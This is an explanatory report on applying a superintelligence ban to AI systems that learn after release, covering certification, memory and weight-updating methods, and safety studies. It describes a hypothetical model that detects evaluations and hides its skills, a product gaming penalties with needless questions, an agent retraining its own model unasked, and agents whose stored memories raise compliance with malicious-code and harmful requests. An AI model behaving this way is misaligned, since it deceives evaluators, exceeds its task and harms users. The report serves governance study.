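# Applying a superintelligence ban to AI systems that keep learning after release

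## Why a test before release assumes a model that does not change

A superintelligence ban is a proposed rule, in national law or by treaty, that would forbid AI systems above some level of ability. The best-known call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories included the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute counts more than 71,000 signatures.

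The statement doesn't specify how to tell whether a system is superintelligent. Its preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the wording in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at most tasks but failed at some would be superintelligent by the second definition but not the first, and AI ability has so far grown unevenly in this way. Beyond either definition, an enforcer needs a capability limit, meaning a stated level of ability above which the ban applies, and a way to tell whether a given system exceeds it.

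A ban can limit the computation used to train a system instead of measuring the system's ability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors could check compliance by tracking the specialised chips used for training. But computation is only a proxy for ability, and the drafters admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. They therefore set the limit low, below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. They also expect the same amount of computation to produce more capable models as algorithms improve, so someone will eventually have to examine the systems themselves.

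Both methods assume that a system's ability has stopped growing by the time the public gets it. Wilf-Townsend (2025) pointed out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that if models can gain ability in use, a measure taken at training time becomes a poorer guide to which models need regulating.

### From training to release

The assumption comes from the way developers build these systems. An AI model is usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over billions or trillions of examples to reduce the model's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides this process into two stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on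 tens or hundreds of thousands of chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones, and the model learns to refuse harmful requests largely at this stage.

The developer next builds the model into a system, adding a chat window, filters, web access and often some form of memory. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models. Deployment means putting the system to its intended use. When somebody types a question, the model works on whatever is in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* estimates that the window of Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about 25 novels. The contents of the window shape the model's answers during the session but do not change its weights.

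In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, describes how developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing a model means that the developer stops changing its weights. If users' complaints later lead the developer to improve the model, it trains a new version, tests that version and replaces the old one.

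Developers freeze their models for practical reasons as much as for safety. A network that learns something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) gives this as the reason current language models are largely static. Transformer adds that malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated itself on every user's reaction, and that even well-meaning users would eventually make it forget its original training. Freezing also ensures, perhaps without developers having intended it, that nothing alters the model after the final round of safety training and testing. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage.

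### What a certificate asserts

Before a model is released, evaluators run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They also do red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke harmful behaviour, and give the model longer tasks to carry out with tools. The developer publishes the results in a model card, which *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2025) compares to a nutrition label. Under a ban, the results would decide whether anyone may run the model at all.

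To issue such a certificate, a regulator receives model M from the developer, tests it and reports that it is below the capability limit. People then use M. As Barez observes, this works only because the model people use is the one the regulator tested. Whoever signs the certificate is vouching that the two are the same, as well as for the test scores.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, states the assumption precisely enough to check. Let *x* be an input and *z* be everything inside the system that can affect its answer, including weights, stored notes and earlier turns of the conversation. The system draws its output from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*), and *z*ₛ,ₜ is the state after turn *t* of session *s*. In a frozen system, *z*ₛ,ₜ = *z*₀,₀ for every *s* and *t*, so the distribution depends on *x* alone. A tester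 who tries enough inputs in March therefore learns something about the system that people will use in September. If *z* can change, the same question may get different answers on different days, or from two customers' copies on the same day.

Certificates of frozen models are far from perfect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which performance on pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that released products interact with outside data sources and other automated systems. These problems arise mostly because evaluators tested too few inputs, or the wrong ones. A changing *z* is a different problem, which more tests of the same snapshot would not fix.

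Many AI products already change after release. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code takes notes on their preferences and feedback. For the purposes of a ban, continual learning is any lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour that its own use causes, whether through context, stored memory or weights. Barez reserves the term for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful note but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

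### A coding assistant after six months

Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot to show what happens to the certificate. Before its release, evaluators ask whether it can generate malware, and it refuses and explains why. They ask whether it can help exploit known software vulnerabilities, and find limited ability and appropriate warnings. They check whether it writes secure code by default, which it does, and CodeBot passes. After release, its weights shift a little each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects one of its suggestions.

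Some of those programmers are security researchers, who discuss vulnerabilities for work. CodeBot learns from them as it does from everybody else, so six months after the test it has learned more about breaking into software, though nobody intended this. The evaluators correctly found that its ability was limited, but the weights have changed since then.

CodeBot's refusals also weaken when users object to them. One user says that he is a security professional and needs the code for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Many of the users who object are honest, or merely annoyed. If the updates favour whatever satisfies users, CodeBot learns that an objection to a refusal usually comes from somebody legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less willing to refuse. Nothing in the network prevents this, because the updates alter the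 same weights that hold its safety training.

Documentation also goes out of date when a model keeps learning. A model card describes one state of a model, which developers identify with a version name such as "GPT-4-0613". Barez asks whether CodeBot becomes a new version after a million interactions or after ten million, and finds no natural boundary. An auditor who reads the card in month six will find an accurate description of an earlier model that is no longer in use.

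CodeBot is hypothetical, and Barez does not estimate the rate at which any of this would happen. The refusal example in particular depends on what the developer lets the system learn from, and keeping disputed refusals out of the updates might greatly reduce the problem. Still, evidence from ordinary retraining offers some support. Chan cites a finding that fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset) can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, even when the data are harmless and commonly used.

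CodeBot is one model that learns from all its users, but a developer could instead let each customer's copy, or instance, learn separately. Wilf-Townsend expects this would produce at least as many models as users. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, updated every minute, for a total of 720,000 new versions a day. Chan considers current evaluations too expensive to repeat continually even without so many models. A system that learns from all its inputs may also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

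### Capability and propensity

CodeBot changed in two ways that a ban would treat differently. Its knowledge of exploits is a capability (what it can do when it tries), and its refusals are a propensity (what it tends to do). Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system's behaviour in terms of both, and most safety testing covers both, since a developer wants to know what a model could do for a criminal and whether it would.

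A superintelligence ban limits how capable a system may be. Drift, the difference between the running system and the version the regulator approved, can therefore be large and harmful without being relevant to the ban. For example, a CodeBot that stops refusing to write malware has become more dangerous but no more capable, so the ban would not catch it. A CodeBot that learns to find new vulnerabilities has moved closer to the limit, even if it refuses to use the skill and does no harm for now.

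Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. The malware test was meant to show whether CodeBot *can* generate malware, but it showed only that CodeBot refuses, which is a fact about propensity. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that current practice includes testing versions of a model without its harmlessness training, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities. A model may also behave differently when it is under test. In another of Barez's scenarios, CodeBot comes to recognise the formal phrasing and systematic probing of an evaluation and grows more cautious. That is a change of propensity, but if the caution extends to holding back its skills, the test no longer measures capability accurately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models already distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected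 as a result.

What an AI system can do also depends on particular facts it has stored, such as a password, and on the tools, permissions and connections it has been given, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call affordances. They set both aside. An assistant that acquires the password to a company's servers can do more than before without having become more intelligent. Whoever writes a capability limit will have to decide whether such a gain counts.

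### How soon the problem arrives

Several of the people who raise this problem doubt that it is urgent. In January 2026 Barez thought continual learning at scale was still "pretty far" off for the leading models. Wilf-Townsend acknowledged that it may never happen, or may amount to little more than better memory of users' needs. Transformer reported that researchers were divided. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspected that the problem was easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought that Nested Learning, a much-praised Google design with fast-changing and slow-changing layers, was probably just "making the model forget a little bit less".

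In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model with 27 billion weights that can adjust its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) reports that they tested it by giving it a broken version of itself to repair. Repairing a fault falls short of six months of learning on the job, so the sceptics may still be right about timing. But their doubts concern general-purpose models whose weights change through everyday use, and AI systems already change after release in other ways. Stored memory is widely used, and Wilf-Townsend notes that the programming company Cursor updates one of its narrower models several times a day.

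*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will offer the public systems that can drift without limit and in ways nobody can interpret. Companies might instead keep such systems in-house and release tested snapshots at intervals. The certificate would then remain valid for products on sale. But this would do little for a prohibition on *development*, which the 2025 statement demands, because the most capable system would be the one still learning inside the company.

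A certificate can become outdated even if the model does not change. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems that learn by trial and reward, argues that fixed behaviour is no safer in the long run, because the world changes around it until it fails or people have to step in. Developers also replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on 29 September (Last Week in AI, 2026), so a certificate for GPT-6 Sol would have covered the newest Sol model for only one week. A new release at least has a name and a date, so a law can require a new test when it appears, whereas CodeBot's changes have no name or date.

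## How deployed systems learn: context, stored memory and weights

A deployed system can change even if nobody touches its weights, because the weights are only one part of the state *z* on which its answers depend. For a language model it can help to write *z* = (*θ*, *m*, *c*), where *θ* is the weights, *m* is whatever the system has stored outside them, and *c* is the text in its context window. On each turn the system receives an input *x*, draws an output *y* from *p*(· | *z*, *x*) and may get feedback *r*, such as a user's correction or an error message. An update mechanism *U* then produces the next state:

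*z*ₛ,ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*z*ₛ,ₜ, *x*ₛ,ₜ, *y*ₛ,ₜ, *r*ₛ,ₜ)

In a frozen system, *U* does not change *z*. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels of continual learning by what *U* can change. In-context learning changes only *c*, which starts empty in the next session. Storage-based learning changes *m*, which later sessions can read. Parameter-based learning changes *θ*. A product can combine all three.

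By this standard, a chatbot that takes the user's previous question into account is not strictly frozen. But as long as the system stores nothing between sessions, each one starts from the same state, so a tester who opens a new window gets the approved version again.

A system's state also affects which inputs it receives next. A user who gets a poor answer rephrases the question, and an agent (a system that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) chooses its own next input whenever it opens a file. Small differences that arise between copies that were identical at release can therefore grow.

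Pacchiardi and colleagues use "parameters" broadly, to include the connections between the models inside a system, so an agent that rewrites its own program code counts as a parameter-based learner even if no weight changes. Fan and colleagues, who got an existing open model to edit its own weights, list code rewriting among the methods that do not change the weights. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a law about changes to "weights" would cover less than one about changes to "parameters".

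### Learning within a session

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything in the context window. If a programmer pastes in the manual of an invented programming language and a few examples, the model may be able to write simple programs in it right away, but it can no longer use the language after the session ends.

The context window is finite, so developers have looked for ways to work around its limit. Wilf-Townsend mentions that Anthropic's Claude writes summaries for itself during long sessions to preserve some of the content. The information available to the model late in a session then depends on what it included in earlier summaries.

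The developer also decides what counts as a session. An agent that works on one project for a week without a break may learn as much within its context as a chatbot with stored memory learns over fifty short conversations. If a ban exempted in-context learning because it disappears when the session ends, a company could bring more of its systems' learning under the exemption by running longer sessions.

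### Learning by taking notes

*What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can improve at its job without a new model. It might learn where to find useful information and which tool to choose, or learn to check that a task is finished. To keep such a lesson for the next session, the system has to store it somewhere.

ReasoningBank, a method that Google researchers and academic colleagues published in 2025, does this in a loop. Suppose a shop employee asks an agent when a certain customer first placed an order. The agent opens a page of recent orders and answers with the oldest date on it. A language model acting as a judge then reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure. The judge has no answer key, but it labels this attempt a failure because the record shows that the page listed only recent orders.

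The system then uses a model to draw a few general lessons from the attempt and adds them to its store. Each lesson has a title, a short description and a few sentences of advice, such as to read the full history, including later pages, before answering a question about a first or last event. The system does the same with successful attempts, whereas many earlier methods kept only successful routines or raw records of what the agent did.

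When a new task arrives, the system looks for relevant lessons in its store. An embedding model turns the task into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. The system compares this list with those of the stored lessons and adds the closest matches to the agent's instructions. If an employee now asks about a customer's first complaint, the agent reads the advice about full histories before it begins.

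A skill library stores working programs instead of advice. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the video game Minecraft, writes a short program for each new task, runs it, and corrects it using the error messages and the state of the game. Once the program works, Voyager saves it with a description of what it does. Later programs can call earlier ones, so a routine for making a pickaxe can become one line in a routine for mining iron. Abilities can therefore build on each other while the weights stay fixed.

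Both methods work through the context window. Advice helps only if the model can follow it, and every lesson the system retrieves takes up space and adds to the cost of the answer. The judge is also a weak point, because if it labels a failure as a success, the system stores bad advice that the agent will read again whenever a similar task comes up.

### Learning from users' reactions

The clearest commercial case of learning through weights is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain). Cursor therefore has a large record of which suggestions programmers accept.

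Cursor uses that record for online reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward where the trials come from live use. Unwanted suggestions from Tab interrupt people, so the model had to learn when to make no suggestion. According to ZenML, a software company that collects such case studies, Cursor trained the model to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance exceeds a target.

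A suitable choice of rewards achieves this. Suppose the target is 25%. Let an accepted suggestion earn 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If a suggestion has probability *q* of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75*q* − 0.25(1 − *q*) = *q* − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when *q* is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will therefore stay silent below the target, without needing a separate filter.

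The training method, called a policy gradient, makes choices that earned a high reward more probable. In its simplest form, the update after each choice *a* with reward *R* is

*θ* ← *θ* + *η* *R* ∇ log *p*(*a* | *z*, *x*),

where *η* is a small step size and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to move each weight so that *a* becomes more likely. The formula assumes that the current model made the choice. Data from last month's model would be a poor guide, so Cursor has to release a new version, collect reactions to it and train again. ZenML puts one cycle at 1.5 to 2 hours.

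C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the version Cursor released on 12 September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and dismissed far fewer. Much of what the model learned was therefore when not to make a suggestion, which is closer to a change in propensity than in capability.

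Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. Developers usually train such agents in simulated environments, but Cursor found that the person directing the agent is much harder to simulate than the computer it works on. Training on live use removes the need to simulate that person. The company produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) about every five hours. It tests each checkpoint on CursorBench, an internal benchmark, and releases it only if it passes the quality checks, according to *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL*.

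The gains for Composer 1.5 were modest. According to daily.dev, a news site for programmers, users kept 2.28% more edits, sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies and waited 10.3% less time. The model also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work, for example by making broken tool calls or asking needless questions to put off an edit.

Other companies could build the same loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an openly available version that trains on users' acceptances and rejections, then deploys the new model if it beats the old one in a live comparison.

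Cursor's products don't fit neatly into the three levels. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, because these lack continuous and autonomous adaptation. Strictly speaking, every Cursor checkpoint is a new version, but an automated process makes several a day from that day's user activity. For the purposes of a ban, this is effectively continual learning, except that someone could test each checkpoint between training and release.

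### Learning from text

A model can train on the text it is working with, as well as on users' reactions. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeats *θ* ← *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*), where *L* measures the model's error on a task such as predicting the next word. Developers use gradient descent in ordinary training, and researchers in three lines of work apply it after release.

In test-time training, the system takes a few such steps on the input it has just received and then answers with the adjusted weights. Given a long contract, for example, it could train by predicting the contract's text until the weights store some of the content, and then answer questions about it. Many versions restore the original weights afterwards, so the change lasts no longer than in-context learning, even though it is made in *θ*. The change persists if the operator keeps the adjusted weights. Some writers,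 including Wilf-Townsend, use "test-time training" as another name for continual learning as a whole.

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), published in 2025 by Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, has a language model write its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes out facts that follow from it in a form suited to training, and in some tasks it also picks settings such as the step size. This material is called a self-edit. An ordinary fine-tuning run then trains the model on the self-edit, and a quiz without the passage measures how much it retained. For this to work well, the model must first learn to write useful self-edits through reinforcement learning, which rewards those that lead to better quiz results. As Fan and colleagues stress, the model chooses the material, but gradient descent still changes the weights. Zweiger and colleagues also found that SEAL suffers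 from catastrophic forgetting, with performance on earlier passages declining as the model absorbs later ones.

Google researchers introduced Nested Learning in 2025 to reduce forgetting through the design of the network. They treat a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Some layers update after every short stretch of text, so they can pick up the details of the present conversation. Others update only after a much longer stretch, too rarely for one conversation to overwrite them. Their trial model, Hope, has no sharp line between memory and weights, because its parts differ only in how often they change. A legal definition that depended on whether "the weights" had changed would cover such a model almost all the time.

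### Editing weights by reasoning

In November 2026 two groups showed that a language model can change weights without gradient descent. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of neural networks and asked it to work out what each part does. Astra identified one small network's game as Breakout from its 17,253 weights, without using tools. It also wrote small networks from scratch that outplayed networks trained with a standard reinforcement learning method for 100 million steps.

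Their most useful demonstration involved Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 800 million weights that tends to repeat itself endlessly while reasoning. Astra traced the loops to a fault in the weights and edited 0.016% of them. The model's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 21% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions, according to Monitor's *Umetna inteligenca popravlja sama sebe* (2026).

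Monitor also relays objections from the software developer Matthew Honnibal. Astra used programming tools and could test several changes, so it did not find the problem just by reading the Qwen model's weights. The edit removed an obstacle to abilities the model already had, and a similar attempt on Google's Gemma 3 failed. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) reports that, according to an audit, changing the model's configuration also recovers much of the performance. For a capability limit, though, the distinction between a new ability and one the model could not use may matter less than it seems, because a test that scored the unedited model at 7.9% would have badly underestimated what the model could do after a tiny edit.

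Takehi and colleagues had a strong model edit a much weaker one. Fan and colleagues instead gave each of four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, a working session to edit its own weights.

A session begins with a diagnostic test of 256 practice mathematics problems. The model receives its graded answers and the share that ran out of tokens before finishing. On each turn after that, it can either run Python code that reads or replaces weights, ask for practice problems to be answered with and without its edit, or read its hidden states, which are the lists of numbers passed between the network's layers. The software blocks gradients and optimisers, so every new weight value comes from code the model wrote. The copy of the model doing the reasoning stays unedited.

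In one session the 27-billion model noted that 80.5% of its answers had run out of tokens, while 96% of those it finished were right. It concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it failed to stop. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers and found a direction *u* that separated the two. For each matrix *W* through which a layer writes its output, it could then apply

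*W* ← *W* − *α* *uu*ᵀ*W*,

which weakens the output along *u* by a fraction *α*. Edits to late layers made matters worse, and the model dropped them. Removing 5% of the direction at layer 8 helped in all three of its tests, so it submitted that edit.

The paired test is what allows the model to tell a good edit from a lucky run. The original and edited versions answer the same *m* problems, *n* times each, with the same random seeds. Let *g* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The change on problem *i* is

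*d*ᵢ = (1/*n*) Σⱼ (*g*ᵢⱼ(edited) − *g*ᵢⱼ(original)),

and the estimated gain is the average of the *d*ᵢ, with a standard error of √(Σᵢ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² / (*m*(*m* − 1))). Comparing each problem with itself removes the noise that would come from one version getting easier questions.

The layer-8 edit raised accuracy on new problems by only 1.1 points. Fan and colleagues then changed the procedure. The model could test up to four edits side by side, and before it submitted one, the software checked that edit on practice problems hidden from the session. In the first eight sessions under these rules, the model withdrew from five and submitted an edit in three. The best edit added 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. According to the model, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, which keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. On 490 unseen problems with eight answers each, the edit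 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1). The other two edits gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain could be chance.

The model also repaired a damaged copy of itself. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model with noise, and the copy then solved nothing. They told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupt. It found the matrix and capped the extreme values. The repaired copy scored 33% on mathematics problems, compared with 58.5% for the original, and 70.2% on image tasks not used in the repair, compared with 84.3%.

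#### How far the result goes

Most of the 6.6-point gain in accuracy probably came from the model finishing more of its answers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, about as much as accuracy rose. This resembles the Qwen repair by Astra more than learning new mathematics, and the gain might shrink if the model had a higher token limit.

The gains also did not accumulate, because every session started again from the base weights and each new edit replaced the last one. Fan and colleagues plot the accuracy of "the model in use" after each of the eight sessions, and the line only rises. That rise depended on the order of the sessions, because the software compared each edit with the base model, not with the version in use. If the best edit had come before the 4.0-point edit, accuracy would have risen to 63.8% and then fallen to 61.3%.

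There is some evidence that this ability comes with size, but it is weak. The smaller models failed. Nine in ten of the 2-billion model's code runs produced errors, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion model ran 17 paired tests, in which its edited version solved no problems, and it withdrew all its edits at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its score from 47.5% to zero. But each of these models had only one complete session on its own weights. At the token limit they all shared, the 27-billion model also withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in later sessions with a lower limit, which left time for many more tests. The smaller models' mistakes were so basic that extra time might not have helped, but nobody has tested this.

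Two months earlier, Wen (2026) concluded in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. Wen found no proof of self-improvement that reliably accelerates. The experiment by Fan and colleagues adds a new way of making changes but does not change that conclusion, since no edited model went on to edit itself.

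Learning after release weakens the case for enforcing a ban through training computation alone. The sessions that produced the largest gains each took a few hours on a single graphics processor. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, three hours come to about 10¹⁹ operations, a thousandth of the threshold for requiring approval in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A session also runs the model only forwards, as ordinary use does, so an inspector monitoring the chip would have trouble telling the two apart.

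### How the routes compare

Changes to a deployed system's context, stored memory and weights differ in how long they last, how soon they take effect, how an operator can undo them and how many people they affect.

| Route | Lasts | Takes effect | To undo it | Reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the session ends | At once | Start a new session | One user |
| Stored memory | Until somebody deletes it | At the next retrieval | Delete the note or program | One user, a team or everybody |
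| Online reinforcement learning (Cursor) | Until later training overrides it | In about 2 hours (Tab) or 5 (Composer) | Restore an earlier checkpoint | All users |
| Test-time training | For one input, unless the operator keeps the weights | After a few training steps | Discard the adjusted weights | Usually one user |
| Self-generated fine-tuning (SEAL) | Until later training overrides it | After a fine-tuning run | Restore earlier weights | Either one user or all |
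| Nested Learning | Briefly in fast layers, longer in slow ones | Continuously | Reset the layers | Either one user or all |
| Self-rewriting (Fan and colleagues) | Until somebody removes the edit | After a session of about 3 hours | Put back the old values | Everyone who uses the edited copy |

Restoring old weights removes a harmful change along with everything useful the model has learned since, whereas an operator can delete one stored note and keep the rest. Self-rewriting is an exception among weight-based methods, because each edit is a short program that specifies which weights it changes and can be undone individually. Fan and colleagues compare this to reverting a commit, a recorded change in a software project. However, an operator can know exactly which weights an edit changed without knowing what the change does.

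Cost explains why products tend to personalise through memory and update weights centrally. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 54 gigabytes, while a user's notes might take a few kilobytes. But an operator could store only how each customer's weights differ from the shared ones. The best self-written edit makes one small adjustment in each of 48 layers and would fit in a very short file, so storage alone won't prevent companies from giving every customer slightly different weights. Putting a lesson in the weights also avoids the small cost that a lesson in the context adds to every later answer.

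### What is in use in late 2026

Every current chatbot and agent learns within its context. In May 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that stored memory was also in wide use, while changes to the weights were still being researched. The main exception is Cursor, which has two products whose weights change several times a day in response to use. Both are specialised for programming, and all users share the updated weights.

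No general-purpose model on the market appears to update its own weights in everyday use. Wilf-Townsend found none in December 2025, and eleven months later Fan and colleagues still described language models as normally being trained once, frozen and deployed. SEAL, Nested Learning and self-rewriting remain research methods.

This covers what companies sell but leaves out what people do with models they run themselves. The Qwen models in these experiments have open weights, so anyone can download and alter them. A person doesn't always decide on the change. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026 that a coding agent doing routine maintenance will sometimes retrain and replace the model it runs on without being told to.

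## What learning in use does to capability and safety

Most measurements of learning in use concern agents that store memories, and companies already sell such agents. Researchers have mostly studied safety and ability in separate experiments. Agents that save lessons from ordinary work usually carry out harmful requests more often afterward. Their ability to do the work improves only a little, and some memory methods make it worse.

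### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models memories of only harmless tasks and then asked them to do harmful things. The models' weights stayed fixed throughout.

In the main experiment, the researchers created the memories with Agent Workflow Memory, which turns records of finished tasks into reusable routines. For web agents, they built the routines from 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop and a forum. They then stopped adding memories and tested the agents on BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, and on 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For simulated household robots, they used 269 harmless chores to build the memory and 269 hazardous instructions to test the robots. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each agent carried out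 before and after it received the memories.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
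| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of about 12 points on BrowserART, 8 on the household test and 3 on Agent-SafetyBench. Luck is unlikely to explain why every model got worse on every test, although Claude's rise on BrowserART, six more harmful acts out of 100, could be luck on its own.

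A second experiment used ReasoningBank, which keeps adding lessons while the agent works. The rate of unsafe behaviour rose early, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B did more than 800 steps of harmless work, and its rate of unsafe behaviour on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a warning about long deployments, though the increase was slow and much smaller than the jumps on BrowserART.

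Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a far larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. They coined "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent brings about through its own learning. After their agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, the share of requests for malicious code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter, so its refusal rate fell by more than its output of working malware rose.

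### Why memories of ordinary work weaken refusals

Zhao and colleagues tested whether retrieved memories make models carry out more harmful requests simply by lengthening the context, since models can behave less reliably when their context is long. They removed the memories and had GPT-4o expand the system instructions (the standing directions at the start of the context) by as much, on average, as the memories had added. On BrowserART, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests with no memories, 51% with memories from ReasoningBank and 38% with the longer instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%.

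The control makes length an unlikely cause, but the added text also spelled out the instructions and their constraints in more detail, which may have made the agents more careful. In the household test, Claude's rate fell from 30.1% to 26.8% with the longer instructions. Equally long text on an irrelevant subject would have made a cleaner comparison.

Zhao and colleagues think this happens because memories of finished tasks describe how to act but never when to refuse. Three annotators read cases in which adding memories had made a safe response unsafe, and assigned each a main cause. In some, the memory included a step that is usually harmless but was dangerous in that setting, such as lighting something. In others, the memory held a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object inside, which the agent applied when it should have refused. These two causes accounted for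 95% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART. Household agents also behaved worse when they retrieved seven or nine memories at a time than when they retrieved one or three.

In the remaining cases, the memory mainly showed the agent how to format its output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. This looks more like a gain in capability than a change in propensity. Such cases made up only 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART, but 39% of Claude's in the household setting. Part of a rise in harmful behaviour can therefore come from the agent getting better at following the format.

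Zhao and colleagues tested whether memories of refusing would make an agent refuse, as memories of acting seem to make it act. They mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks with experience from harmless ones. When the agent stored only its successes on the harmful tasks, it became even less safe. When it stored refusals, with or without successes, unsafe behaviour rose much less. But the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it had begun to refuse those too, so an operator who saves every refusal may end up with a safer product that customers find useless.

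Shao and colleagues partly restored their coding agent's safety by instructing it to treat its memories as reference only and to decide independently. Refusals recovered from 54.4% to 66.9%, and harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1% of requests, but the agent was still much less safe than it had been at the start.

### Shortcuts that earn good ratings

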